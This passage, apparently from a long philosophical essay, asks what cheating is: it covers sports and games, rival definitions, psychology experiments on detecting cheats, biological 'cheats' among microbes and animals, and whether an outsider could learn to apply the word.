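MacRae would count some deliberate fouls as cheating even when the referee punishes them. Suppose a basketball player fouls an opponent who was about to score, and the opponent misses both of her free throws. The penalty has not made up for the chance she lost, and if this helps the fouler's team to win, MacRae thinks the fouler may have cheated. Nobody can be sure, because nobody knows whether the shot would have gone in. But he does not say that all deliberate fouls are cheating, and the first step needs only some that clearly are not, such as a late foul that stops the clock and gives the opponents a fair chance to score.

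The best cases for the second step come from outside organised sport. The legal theorist Stuart Green gives the example of someone who pushes into a queue. Few queues have a written rule, but the people in them easily recognise a cheat. Children also easily recognise cheating in hide-and-seek, though most have never seen its rules in writing.

In a video game, the program acts as a rulebook that players mostly cannot break. *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* (2025) considers the idea that a player cheats by going outside the "magic circle", a term for a game's boundary that comes from the historian Johan Huizinga. On this view, someone might cheat at *The Legend of Zelda* by looking up help in a magazine, or even by drawing maps on notebook paper. Probably few players would object to the maps, and more would object to the magazine. The program runs the same way in both cases,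 so if only one is cheating, players must have drawn the boundary themselves.

A baseball example is more doubtful. In 1887, Reddy Mack of Louisville crossed home plate and then got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher, which let a teammate score. The rules at the time only barred base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a runner when he crossed the plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the story from Russell, who approved of the call on the grounds that baseball would otherwise have turned into wrestling. But Mack may have been a clever reader of the rules and not a cheat, so the queue is a safer example for the second step.

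### The ethos of a game

In 1981 Fred D'Agostino proposed that a game has both rules and an ethos, the set of unofficial, implicit conventions that determine how the rules apply in concrete circumstances. For example, friends playing football in a park often ignore offside, which professionals could never do. An ethos might explain why many spectators treat Suárez's handball as a desperate play with a known penalty and Henry's as something worse.

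Suárez acted openly while Henry got away with it, but we can't sort fouls from cheating by openness alone. The philosopher Bernard Gert describes a chief executive who cheats openly at his company's golf tournament, presumably because nobody dares to object. And a poker player who bluffs deceives everyone at the table without cheating them. We still need to refer to the practice, because whether openness excuses a breach and whether deception is part of the fun depend on the game and on what its players have come to accept.

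But the ethos can excuse too much. Rogers Hornsby, a great hitter of the 1920s, claimed that somebody had cheated in every one of his 2,259 major-league games. If breaking a rule stops being cheating once it is customary, Hornsby was wrong and had seen hardly any cheating. Randolph Feezell came close to this view of spitballs, which he thought were too much a part of baseball to be cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that appealing to convention provides no way to distinguish good conventions from bad ones. A team might, for example, have a convention of never passing to black players.

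MacRae adds that D'Agostino's conventions govern how officials interpret the rules, but successful cheats make sure officials have nothing to interpret. So the conventions can't explain how cheating gets into the game.

These objections are weaker if an ethos consists of what players hold one another to rather than what they usually do. A pitcher who hides grease under his cap knows that the other side would object if they found it. Even if many pitchers do the same, the hiding is evidence that they have not agreed to allow it. If they greased the ball openly and nobody minded, it would be reasonable to say that spitballs were no longer cheating, just as the villagers' rule about hedges may lapse. This version of the ethos also covers what no official sees, because players can still expect things of each other when the referee is not looking. An ethos in this sense can be a bad one, but the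 argument requires only that it exists.

An ethos has to distinguish disapproval of how someone gains an advantage in the contest from disapproval of bad manners, or else all bad manners would be cheating. In the last seconds of a basketball game that one side can no longer win, American professionals usually let the leading team hold the ball until time runs out. Occasionally a player scores instead, and even his own teammates are embarrassed. MacRae, in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, argues that this player has broken an unwritten agreement but has not cheated, since scoring is what basketball players ordinarily try to do.

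Whether an act is cheating is a separate question from whether it is part of the game. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, argues that roulette is not a test of skill, so the only purpose we can assume in a player who is there for the money is to win it. He concludes that, for such a player, using a magnet to fool the croupier is part of roulette, while robbing the croupier is not. A casino would throw out both players. Even if he is right, the player with the magnet has cheated, and Hemmingsen calls it cheating throughout.

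### Would a fuller rulebook do?

A formalist can reply that these examples show only that rulebooks are incomplete. After the 1887 match, baseball changed its rules to forbid interference by players who were no longer runners. Football leagues have made diving, or pretending to have been fouled, a yellow-card offence. A sign could state the rules of a queue. Perhaps a long enough rulebook would list everything that counts as cheating and distinguish it from ordinary fouls, and then nobody would need an ethos.

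The usual answer is that even the longest rulebook would have what Hart called open texture. But the formalist can accept this and say that where the rules are unclear, it is equally unclear whether anyone has cheated.

A better answer uses a distinction that García-Carpintero takes from John Rawls, between rules considered as a blueprint and the same rules in force among actual people. Suppose that a member of the village club has written a thousand-clause rulebook for maze races but left it in a drawer. It states exactly what would count as cheating. But a man who climbs a hedge has not cheated by breaking the clause that forbids this, because the club has never adopted the rulebook. Adding a clause that declares the rules in force would not change this, because the club would not have adopted that clause either.

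So cheating would depend on a practice even if a rulebook could anticipate everything, because people have to put the rules in force and the rules have to bind the person who breaks them. The conclusion would therefore be true even if the second step of the argument were false. This applies the source claim from the start to cheating, and it does not yet require an observer.

### Three definitions

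A definition of cheating should say what cheating requires besides breaking a rule. In *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* (2006), Green defines it roughly as violating a fair and fairly enforced rule with the intent to gain an advantage over someone with whom one has a cooperative, rule-governed relationship. Gert, in *Morality* (1998), treats it as breaking the rules or standards that participants in a voluntary activity expect each other to follow, in order to get what the activity offers. MacRae, who discusses only sport, says that in central cases a cheat violates the sport's norms in a way that is both functionally and ethically wrong, in pursuit of a false or unearned victory. "Functionally" wrong means wrong as a move in the game, as a wrong answer on a logic test is wrong without being immoral.

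Under all three definitions, whether someone has cheated depends partly on their purpose. A runner in the maze who mistakes a gap for a path in the dark and goes through it has broken the rule but has not cheated. MacRae notes that a careless foul can turn into cheating if the player then deliberately conceals it.

None of the three requires deception. The chief executive cheats at golf in front of his employees, and the queue-jumper pushes ahead of people who can see her. MacRae sets both cases aside as marginal because no official is present, but he also counts some open fouls as cheating.

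Green and MacRae disagree about whether a cheat must be seeking an advantage over somebody. Green thinks so, while MacRae thinks this is common but unnecessary. In MacRae's view, if two teams each deliberately injure the other's best player, both have cheated even if neither gains anything, because they have replaced a test of skill with something else. He thinks players who take a bribe to lose are corrupt but have not cheated, because the unearned victory goes to their opponents. He treats Rosie Ruiz as a central case of cheating. She joined the 1980 Boston Marathon less than a mile from the end and was the winner for about a week.

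Gert puts the most emphasis on trust. A person who sits down to play cards lets the others assume that she will follow the rules, and she exploits that assumption if she cheats. But she need not have promised anything, and Gert lists "Do not cheat" as a separate moral rule from "Keep your promises" and "Do not deceive". Green's requirement that the rule be fair and fairly enforced addresses cases where the trust has already gone. If every other runner goes over the hedges, for example, a runner who does the same may only be keeping up.

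### Russell's doubt

J. S. Russell, who argued that umpires' calls can be false, thinks it is a mistake to look for a definition of cheating. In a 2014 article on whether there is a distinctive conception of cheating "in Sport (or Anywhere Else)", he objects that the word is vague and covers too wide a range of wrongs. He removes every part of Gert's and Green's definitions that has an exception and is left with only the improper pursuit of an advantage, which fraud and theft also involve.

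Some of Russell's examples cast doubt even on that. A golfer with a "vanity handicap" pretends to be better than he is. He gets fewer extra strokes, which puts him at a disadvantage, but people still say he is cheating. A woman who looks under a card at solitaire cheats, although she has no opponent. Russell recommends that we stop arguing about whether something is cheating and discuss the particular principles it violates.

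MacRae replies that a concept can have clear central cases even if people also use the word loosely. People say they love strawberry ice cream, but the word "love" is still useful for understanding marriage. Someone can also "bribe" a five-year-old to go to bed, but that use of the word derives from cases involving officials and money. MacRae also distinguishes cheating from fraud and theft, which violate norms of cooperation, from which everyone can gain. A contest is supposed to produce a winner and a loser, and cheating breaks the norms for doing so fairly.

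This reply works reasonably well for sport, but it treats queues and exams, which Green's definition fits well, as marginal cases of cheating. MacRae also says he is revising the ordinary word because a revised one would be more useful, so he cannot show that the ordinary word already marks out a single wrong. Russell may be right that it does not, but the argument about practices still stands, because each of his examples is improper only by the standards of something people do together or, in solitaire, of a game the player has taken up. If the solitaire player had decided before dealing to allow herself one look, she would have been playing an easier game honestly.

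### Looking for cheats with four cards

Psychologists have studied what people look for when they try to detect cheats. Their main tool is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must turn over only the cards that could show that the rule is false. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3.

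Leda Cosmides, Clark Barrett and John Tooby used the puzzle in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (2010). When the rule merely describes something, usually 5% to 30% of people pick the right cards. When it is a rule of exchange, which says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, usually 65% to 80% do. The logic is the same in both cases, and with the exchange rule the cards to check are those for the person who took the benefit and the person who did not meet the requirement.

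Critics had suggested that people reason well about any rule of permission, whether or not cheating is involved. To test this, the three psychologists kept one such rule, that pupils assigned to a certain school must live in a certain town, and changed the story around it. In one version, the people who handled the assignments might have broken the rule on purpose to benefit their own children, and about two thirds of participants chose the right cards. In another, the same people might have broken it only by mistake, and fewer than half of participants chose correctly. The rate was lower still when the people handling the assignments also had nothing to gain. The same two cards were correct in every version, because a mistaken assignment breaks the rule as much as a dishonest one does.

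The results do not establish Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby's conclusion that the mind has a specialised system for detecting cheats, which natural selection produced because exchange cannot survive if cheats go unnoticed. Dan Sperber and colleagues had argued in the 1990s that people solve the puzzle whenever a story makes the forbidden combination stand out, and a story about dishonest parents may do this better than one about clerical errors. The results better support the more modest claim that people distinguish a cheat from someone who breaks a rule by accident, as Green's and Gert's definitions do. This gives Russell's critics some support, though he could answer that here too people are looking for the improper pursuit of an advantage.

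### Cheating that nobody detects

Turning over a card to check for cheating makes sense only if the cheating could already have happened. But two of the accounts above connect cheating with detection. Wolf-Root holds that a rule is a genuine rule of a game only if someone could detect a violation from within the game. He therefore places the ban on drugs outside the rules of the single race, since nobody can test a sprinter during it.

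Wolf-Root's condition requires only that someone could detect a breach, not that anyone does, but even this seems too strong. A child who peeks between her fingers while counting at hide-and-seek has cheated, even if she is careful enough that only she will ever know. Wolf-Root imagines a similar case, in which a quarterback has let some air out of the footballs and is the only player able to feel the difference, but he leaves it unresolved. If the cheat's own knowledge counts as detection, the condition excludes very little. If it doesn't, the condition implies that the child has broken no rule of hide-and-seek, which is hard to believe.

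MacRae says that cheating occurs only if at least one official fails to detect it. On this view, a referee who spots a handball in time prevents the cheating and leaves only an attempt. This is an odd account of the ordinary word, because we speak of catching people in the act of cheating. But MacRae's view is the opposite of the verdict claim, since an official's judgement would stop an act from being cheating and could never make it cheating.

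Henry's handball would have been cheating even if no camera had recorded it. But it was cheating only because other people had put the rules of football in force and were relying on him to follow them. The same is true of the climber, whom nobody saw but who had signed the club's entry sheet.

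## Cheating among microbes and animals

Biologists routinely call some bacteria cheats, although bacteria have no rules and no expectations of one another. They also apply the word to slime moulds and cuckoos, and *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* lists known cheats ranging from genes and viruses to animals. If these descriptions are literally true in the ordinary sense of the word, cheating does not depend on a practice with rules or expectations.

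### Iron that somebody else collected

Bacteria need iron, which often occurs in forms they cannot absorb. Many release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and make it available to cells. Any nearby cell with a matching receptor can use a siderophore, even one it did not make. Making siderophores takes resources, so a cell that keeps the receptor but stops making the molecule uses fewer resources to get its iron.

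In *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, a review that also covers bacteria, Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021) compare cheating to a public goods game. Each of *N* players can put resources into a common pot. The contents are multiplied by *M* and shared equally, so a player gets back *M*/*N* for each unit contributed. With ten players and *M* = 3, one unit becomes three, and the contributor gets back 0.3. When *M* is greater than 1 but less than *N*, the group gains from every contribution, but each player does better by giving nothing. Cells don't need to decide anything for this to apply, because those that give less leave more descendants.

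This also happens outside the laboratory. For *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (2017), Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues collected 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* bacteria from eight soil and eight pond communities. In 14 of the 16 communities they found strains that made little or none of a siderophore called pyoverdine. They grew eight of these non-producers separately in a medium with little available iron, where they did worse than producers. They then mixed each with a producer whose pyoverdine it could use. Four outgrew the producer, which the researchers took as strong evidence of cheating, and the other four still lost. All eight did badly against producers whose pyoverdine did not fit their receptors, probably because it locked the iron away from them. Whether a strain can cheat therefore depends on which producer it grows with.

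### The intended recipient

In 2014 Ghoul, Griffin and West, in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, proposed a definition meant to cover all such cases. A trait is cheating if it meets two conditions:

- It benefits the cheat and costs a cooperator, when both effects are measured in inclusive fitness.
- These effects arise because the cooperator directs cooperative behaviour at the cheat "rather than the intended recipient".

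Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction together with its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

The word "intended" is surprising in a definition that has to cover bacteria. Ghoul and her co-authors knew that some biologists already thought "cheating" wrongly implied a mind, and they justified the term by treating the individual as a "maximizing agent". Natural selection tends to produce organisms that behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, so we can say what a behaviour is for without supposing that anything intends it. The intended recipients of a siderophore would then be the cells whose benefit explains why siderophore production spread, such as the producer's close relatives.

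Leeks and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2014 definition, later restated it without "intended". In their version, the benefits and costs must arise because the cheat, rather than another cooperator, benefits from the cooperation. They define cooperation as a trait that increases another individual's reproductive success and evolved at least partly because it does, so their definition of cheating depends on past selection. A siderophore therefore has the function of supplying other cells with iron, much as a heart has the function of pumping, and neither version of the definition requires anyone to have intended anything.

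### Counting spores

Biologists apply such a definition to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When its cells starve, tens of thousands gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into tough spores and the rest die or stay as they are. The cells have to exchange signals to do this. Some mutants make hardly any spores by themselves but plenty when mixed with normal cells.

Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, distinguish between defecting, exploiting and cheating. A strain defects if it makes significantly fewer spores alone than the normal strain does alone. It exploits a partner if a larger proportion of its cells become spores in a mixture than when it is alone. It cheats if it is a defector that, by exploiting its partner, does better than the partner in the mixture.

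Suppose that a biologist tests a mutant and gets these invented results:

| Strain | Cells at the start | Spores | Proportion that became spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, alone | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Mutant, alone | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Normal, in the mixture | 90,000,000 | 720,000 | 0.8% |
| Mutant, in the mixture | 10,000,000 | 400,000 | 4% |

The mutant defects, because alone it makes a thousandth as many spores as the normal strain. It exploits the normal strain, because its cells are 4,000 times as likely to become spores in the mixture as they are alone. To test for cheating, Schaal and her co-authors compare the two strains within the mixture:

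*W* = log₁₀(mutant spores ÷ mutant cells at the start) − log₁₀(normal spores ÷ normal cells at the start)

Here *W* is log₁₀(0.04) − log₁₀(0.008), or about 0.7, which is positive, so the mutant cheats. If it had made only 40,000 spores in the mixture, its proportion would have been 0.4% and *W* about −0.3. The mutant would not have cheated then, but it would still have exploited the normal strain, since 0.4% is 400 times its proportion alone.

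The researchers grew each strain for four days in rich or poor medium before mixing and starving them. The medium had no detectable effect on how many spores a strain produced alone, but the mutants' advantage in mixtures generally shrank or disappeared if either strain had come from the poor medium. Whether a mutant cheated could therefore depend on what its partner had been eating before they were mixed. The researchers could discover this only because they define cheating by something they can measure by counting colonies on a plate.

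The criterion is exact, but biologists do not all use the same one. Schaal et al. do not require the normal strain to do worse in the mixture than it does alone. If 1% of its cells had become spores in the mixture, as they did when it was alone, *W* would still have been positive. Leeks et al. would not have counted that as cheating, because their test does require the cooperator to do worse. Biologists choose the test, as baseball officials chose the dimensions of the strike zone, but whether a mutant passes depends on how the strains perform.

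### A virus that borrows its shell

Leeks and his co-authors think that cheating is especially common among viruses, and one of their clearest examples is a form of poliovirus called DI PV1. A virus particle is a set of genes inside a protein shell, which carries the genes from one cell to the next. DI PV1 has lost all the genes for making the shell, so it can't spread between cells by itself. But if normal poliovirus infects the same cell, copies of DI PV1 get into the shells that the normal virus makes. Because DI PV1 is shorter, the cell copies it faster, and the copies also get into shells more readily. In mixed infections, the shells end up holding more than a thousand times as many copies of DI PV1 as of the normal virus.

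Virologists had studied DI PV1 for decades as a "defective interfering genome" before anyone called it a cheat. "Defective" is a reasonable description, since the genome lacks something its ancestors needed to spread, but the defect harms the normal virus.

### Literal cheating or a metaphor?

Some biologists object to using words like "cheating" for microbes and animals. In *Origin of phagotrophic eukaryotes as social cheaters in microbial biofilms* (2007), Gáspár Jékely proposed that the ancestors of complex cells began as cheats living among cooperating bacteria. In a review published with the article, Igor Zhulin wrote that he disliked applying "cheating", "altruism", "exploitation" and "cooperation" to non-humans because all these words require intent. He granted that ecologists had legitimate definitions for them.

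Richard Dawkins had answered a similar complaint about *The Selfish Gene*. He defined altruism by an act's effects on the survival prospects of those involved, regardless of motive. An oak tree has no emotions and cannot calculate, but he was willing to call it altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded neighbouring saplings less.

This is a good defence of biologists' right to define their terms. Physicists define "work" so that someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it, and nobody considers this a mistake. But holding the box still takes effort, whatever the definition. Similarly, defining cheating by its effects does not show that a virus does what the climber did in the hedge maze, and there are at least two reasons to think the virus does not.

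One difference is that an organism counts as a biological cheat only if it succeeds. The four *Pseudomonas* strains that used a producer's pyoverdine and still lost were not cheats in those contests. The climber, by contrast, would have cheated even if he had finished last.

The other reason is that the standard in the biological definition doesn't count against the cheat. That standard comes from cooperative behaviour, which has recipients whose benefit explains why it evolved. When a cuckoo lays an egg in a reed warbler's nest and the warbler raises the chick, the warbler's parental care has gone wrong by that standard, because it has gone to the wrong chick. The cuckoo's egg has done what selection favoured in cuckoo eggs. In the maze, the mismatch between the route and the rules counts against the climber, whereas nothing counts against the cuckoo unless we add a rule that it should raise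 its own young.

Some biologists use a definition slightly closer to the ordinary idea, calling an organism a cheat only if it evolved from a lineage of cooperators. DI PV1 qualifies because it descends from complete polioviruses, whereas a cuckoo that exploits another species is only a parasite. This resembles the difference between the climber, who had entered the race, and the postman, who had not. However, the climber took on an obligation by signing an entry sheet, whereas DI PV1 has no obligation to cooperate just because its ancestors made shells.

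The biologists' statements are therefore literally true in the biological sense of "cheating", and they would be true even without an evaluator. In the ordinary sense of the word they are metaphors, because microbes are not bound by rules and do not trust one another. The statements do not show that a person could cheat without a social practice.

### Would "exploiter" do as well?

If "cheat" is misleading, biologists could drop it, but they already use the obvious replacement, "exploiter", for something else. Schaal and her co-authors also studied strains of *M. xanthus* from California, India and Taiwan that all made plenty of spores alone. In some pairings, one strain exploited the other without being a defector. If one good cooperator displaces another, the population can still make spores, but if a defector takes over, the population may crash or die out. A biologist who called both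 kinds of strain exploiters would need another word to tell them apart.

The term "parasite" is also too broad. Leeks et al. treat cheating as a special kind of parasitism, in which the cheat uses a cooperative trait the same way cooperators do. A cell that takes up iron from a neighbour's siderophore is a cheat in this sense, but one that digests its neighbour is not. The distinction helps predict when cheats will spread. They do well where they often meet cooperators and badly where relatives stay together, because then they mostly meet other cheats.

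A cheat can contribute less to cooperation or make others contribute more. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* build a stalk that holds up a ball of spores, and only the spores reproduce. A lineage can cheat by turning more of its own cells into spores. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2022) describes a mathematical model in which selection can also favour individuals that make others cooperate more, and then favour resistance to this manipulation.

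A newly coined word could capture all these distinctions without suggesting blame. Biologists would lose convenience and a familiar comparison with human affairs, which may help them think of hypotheses but may also lead them to see cheats too readily. Ecologists had long assumed that cheating was widespread among species that cooperate with one another. A working group at UC Santa Barbara reviewed dozens of studies of such species and found many poor partners, but little evidence that these partners gained an advantage while putting the other species at a disadvantage, as the definition requires. West, Griffin and Gardner warn in *Social semantics* that scientists can end up in disputes merely because they use one term for different things. An exact definition of "cheat" avoids that problem among biologists, but not between biologists and everyone else.

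### Bees that remove eggs

Nothing in these cases responds to cheating as cheating. Biologists speak of "policing" in bacteria, and *Pyocyanin Restricts Social Cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues, 2018) lists it as a keyword. But a toxin can harm some cells more than others without assessing any of them. Animals are better candidates for non-human evaluators, because some of them detect a particular act and respond to it.

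Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Biologists put a worker's relatedness to her own son at 0.5, to the queen's sons at 0.25, and to a half-sister's son at 0.125. A queen usually mates with ten or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15. More copies of her genes therefore reach the next generation if the queen's sons replace the sons of other workers, and more still if her own sons replace the queen's.

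In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported giving honeybee colonies male eggs, some laid by workers and some by queens. The bees removed nearly all the workers' eggs within a day, while many more of the queens' eggs survived. Biologists call this worker policing.

A bee that removes only some eggs is applying a test, much as the sensor at the maze gate does, and she can get it wrong. She might leave a worker's egg alone if it happened to smell like a queen's, which would be an error by the standard that selection supplies. So she may count as an evaluator of eggs, but it is less plausible that she is judging a cheat. She acts on the egg and need not know who laid it, and nothing suggests that she accepts a rule against laying. On these numbers, selection favours a worker who removes other workers' eggs and lays her own.

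### Fish that punish and coyotes that stay away

The review *Punishment* recounts Clutton-Brock and Parker's classic definition of punishment, in which one animal cheats by lowering its partner's payoff, the partner accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the partner.

Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, seem to be a case of cheating that doesn't depend on a human evaluator. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* describes experiments in which pairs of cleaners fed from models of the larger fish, and males were aggressive to females that cheated by eating the food they preferred. Females were less likely to cheat again after more severe aggression, and they cooperated less when the experimenters prevented males from punishing them. Females did not punish males, so if there is a rule against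 cheating, only the males enforce it.

Punishers in other species also tend to be dominant animals that benefit from the cooperation they enforce, according to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*. The same article says some researchers prefer to call the behaviour harassment, because it often changes what the victim does immediately without any clear lasting effect. Many cooperative animals may not punish at all. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that mothers who shared a nest did not punish "lazy" partners.

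A punisher may not distinguish cheating from an inability to help. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, studied a species in which subordinate fish help a breeding pair in return for being allowed to stay. They manipulated whether subordinates could perform two kinds of help and, as their title indicates, found that some of the resulting defection was punished. The subordinates had not chosen to shirk, so a human who understood the situation would not call them cheats. Similarly, people in the card experiments by Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby were less inclined to look for violations that could only be accidents.

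Play among dogs, wolves and coyotes comes closer to the ordinary idea of cheating because it involves something like trust. Play-fighting includes bites and slams that could start a real fight. Before or during play, an animal may crouch on its forelegs with its rump in the air, a signal called a play bow. The biologist Marc Bekoff found that bows were especially common just before or after hard, head-shaking bites, as if to show that the bite was still play. He also reported that animals that invited others to play and then attacked them had trouble finding partners afterwards. He concluded that canids have rules of fair play and enforce them by avoiding those who break them.

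This resembles Gert's account of cheating, in which a cheat exploits the expectation that everyone will follow the rules. A coyote that answers a bow lowers its guard, and the deceiver takes advantage of that. But a simpler explanation for the avoidance is that a coyote bitten hard may stay away from the biter as it would from a porcupine, without judging the bite unfair.

### Do animals have norms?

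The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra think that researchers define norms too narrowly by assuming that they require language, explicit rules or a special kind of moral thought. They propose starting with patterns of behaviour that members of a community conform to and maintain through social interaction, whatever goes on in the animals' minds. Researchers could then investigate how each species maintains its patterns, whether by punishment, teaching, or a preference for doing what others do. Human norms vary in the same way, since people follow many customs that they could not state and rarely enforce, such as how far apart to stand.

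Critics reply that a pattern can be social and stable without anyone treating it as correct. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with other apes, connects norms with a sense of how "we" do things, which leads people to object even when the victim is somebody else. Katrin Riedl, Tomasello and others tested this in 2012 by giving chimpanzees a chance to take stolen food away from a thief. Chimpanzees retaliated when the food had been their own, but dominant ones did not punish thieves who had robbed another chimpanzee. This is evidence against one form of norm enforcement in captive chimpanzees, but weaker evidence against norms in general, because, as Andrews and Westra would point out, a community can maintain a norm without bystanders who punish.

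The disagreement is partly about the word "norm", but for cheating the critics' demands seem closer to what is needed. Other kinds of evaluation require much less of an animal. A bee applies a standard when it sorts eggs, and a dog creates one just by wanting a ball. To judge that another animal has cheated, an animal would have to respond to the breach itself, not just the harm. It would react differently to a deceptive attack than to an equally painful accident, and would sometimes react to a breach that did it no harm. It would also help if the animal refrained from such breaches itself, since otherwise it may only be protecting its own interests.

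None of this requires speech, and researchers could test for it in coyotes. One coyote could watch two others each play with a third. One of the two bows and then attacks, while the other bites just as hard by accident and immediately bows again. If the onlooker later avoided only the deceiver, the porcupine explanation would be less convincing, though the onlooker might still be predicting which animal was more likely to hurt it. If it also avoided a deceiver too small to hurt anyone, that would be better evidence that it was judging how the deceiver had played.

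## Whether an outsider could apply the word "cheating"

The visitor to the hedge maze, who had never heard of racing, might misjudge whether squeezing through a gap was cheating. If the insider claim is right, watching longer would not help him unless he came to share the concerns of the people who use the word.

The best-known argument for something like this claim is about thick concepts in general. Bernard Williams introduced the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the use of such concepts is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". "Cheating" is guided by the world because whether the climber cheated depends on what he did and which race he had entered. It is action-guiding because a runner often has a reason not to take a shortcut if taking it would be cheating. Williams also thought thick concepts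 tend to have a point only within a particular outlook. "Chaste" has little use outside a certain kind of sexual morality, and "cheating" might have little use among creatures that never did anything together under rules.

### McDowell's argument

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued against the view that an evaluative word is a description with an attitude added. If "cheating" worked like that, we could remove the disapproval and keep a neutral description of exactly the same acts. An outsider could then learn the description and predict what people would call cheating, with no idea why they minded it. McDowell thought this was impossible for words like "courageous". His argument would apply to cheating as follows:

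1. Acts of cheating share no pattern that is visible in purely descriptive terms.
2. So someone who does not grasp the point of calling acts cheating could not extend the word to new cases.
3. So applying the word requires sharing the concerns of the people who use it, or at least entering into them.

Philosophers call the lack of a descriptive pattern shapelessness. Even if cheating is shapeless, it still depends on the facts. If two races were alike in every descriptive detail, including what the runners knew and expected, then either somebody cheated in both or nobody cheated in either. But someone who did not know the word might see no pattern in a complete list of acts of cheating, which would include touching a ball, looking between one's fingers, and joining a long run near its end. McDowell argued only that this is possible. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that McDowell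 claimed to be removing a "prejudice" against shapelessness, and finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature.

In a passage that *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) quotes, McDowell accepts that someone might predict a community's use of a word without sharing its admiration for the acts the word describes. He denies that she could do so without trying to make sense of that admiration. An anthropologist who considers racing a waste of time could therefore learn to apply "cheating". So McDowell's argument supports a weaker claim than the insider claim, namely that an outsider has to understand the community's concerns but need not share them.

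### A shoe, a calculator and a hedge

Suppose an outsider studies a thousand past cases, each labeled "cheating" or "not cheating". Her records describe how people moved and what equipment they used, but not what they were trying to do or what they expected of one another. She then has to classify three new cases.

A sprinter wins in a shoe with a carbon plate that returns some of the energy of each stride, and no rule mentions plates. The outsider knows from her records that banned drugs and spiked shoes both make sprinters faster, but that only the drugs count as cheating. She cannot tell from the plate's mechanics which of these it resembles in the relevant way. People who follow sprinting would ask whether the other runners could have bought the shoe, whether the winner hid it, and how far a race is supposed to test equipment, and they might still disagree even if they knew all this.

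An exam candidate uses a calculator that she has not declared. If the exam tests mental arithmetic and she knows it, she has cheated. But she could press the same keys in an exam that allows calculators and requires candidates to declare them only so that someone can check for stored notes. If hers contains no notes and she forgot to declare it, she has broken a rule without cheating.

In a neighbouring village's maze race, the only posted rule is to reach the gate before sunset, and a runner climbs over a hedge. An outsider who had concluded that cheating means breaking posted rules would clear him, but someone who understood that a maze tests whether people can find their way would suspect him. He has cheated if the runners were all relying on one another to keep to the paths, but not if the village accepts any route to the gate.

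The outsider would do badly on these cases, as McDowell would expect. But she would do much better if her records also described what each activity was for and what the participants expected of one another. She could state these facts about people without evaluating anything. "The runners expected one another to keep to the paths" is a description, even though it describes a view about how runners should behave. The cases therefore show that she needs facts about people's concerns, but they don't show that she needs anything more. McDowell could answer that anyone who uses these facts to decide new cases has already entered into the concerns. But if that is all it takes to enter into them, an outsider can do it by research.

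### Learning a word from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012). People learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it correctly to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common, even if it is enormously complex, and that people have learned to recognize it.

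One possible reply draws on Wittgenstein's view that games have no single feature in common and are connected only by overlapping similarities. The same may be true of cheating. The queue-jumper and the climber both skip something that other people put up with. The climber and the child who peeks at hide-and-seek both act unseen. The child and an exam candidate with hidden notes both look at something that makes their task easier. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would answer that all four share a disjunctive property, since each skips something, acts unseen or looks at something helpful. This property is far too broad to define cheating, because a gardener working alone also acts unseen. An accurate one would have to be much more complicated.

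Tsu reports the philosopher Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that learners pick up patterns they cannot state, but Tsu thinks they would then need to explain how. That is a fair request, but people recognise faces without being able to say how, so the failure to state a pattern is weak evidence that there isn't one.

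A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows only that learners pick up some pattern, and we might be able to state that pattern only with words like "unfair". McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects but that physics has no way of grouping them together. People learn what a tin opener is from a few examples because they know what it is for. So a word can be easy to learn even if the things it applies to share no pattern at a lower level of description.

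The tin openers also count against the insider claim, since someone who never eats tinned food can sort them as well as anyone. Väyrynen argues more generally that if evaluative words are shapeless, many other words are too. For example, there may be no way to say what all pains have in common without using psychological terms. If so, the lack of a descriptive pattern would not show that a word has anything to do with values, let alone that its users must share them.

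### Splitting the concept

Elstein and Hurka grant that nobody can work out which acts are courageous without making evaluations, but they deny that this prevents us from analysing "courageous" into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. They think McDowell wrongly assumed that the descriptive part must pick out exactly the right acts by itself. It could instead specify a general type of act, and the evaluative part could determine which acts of that type are courageous.

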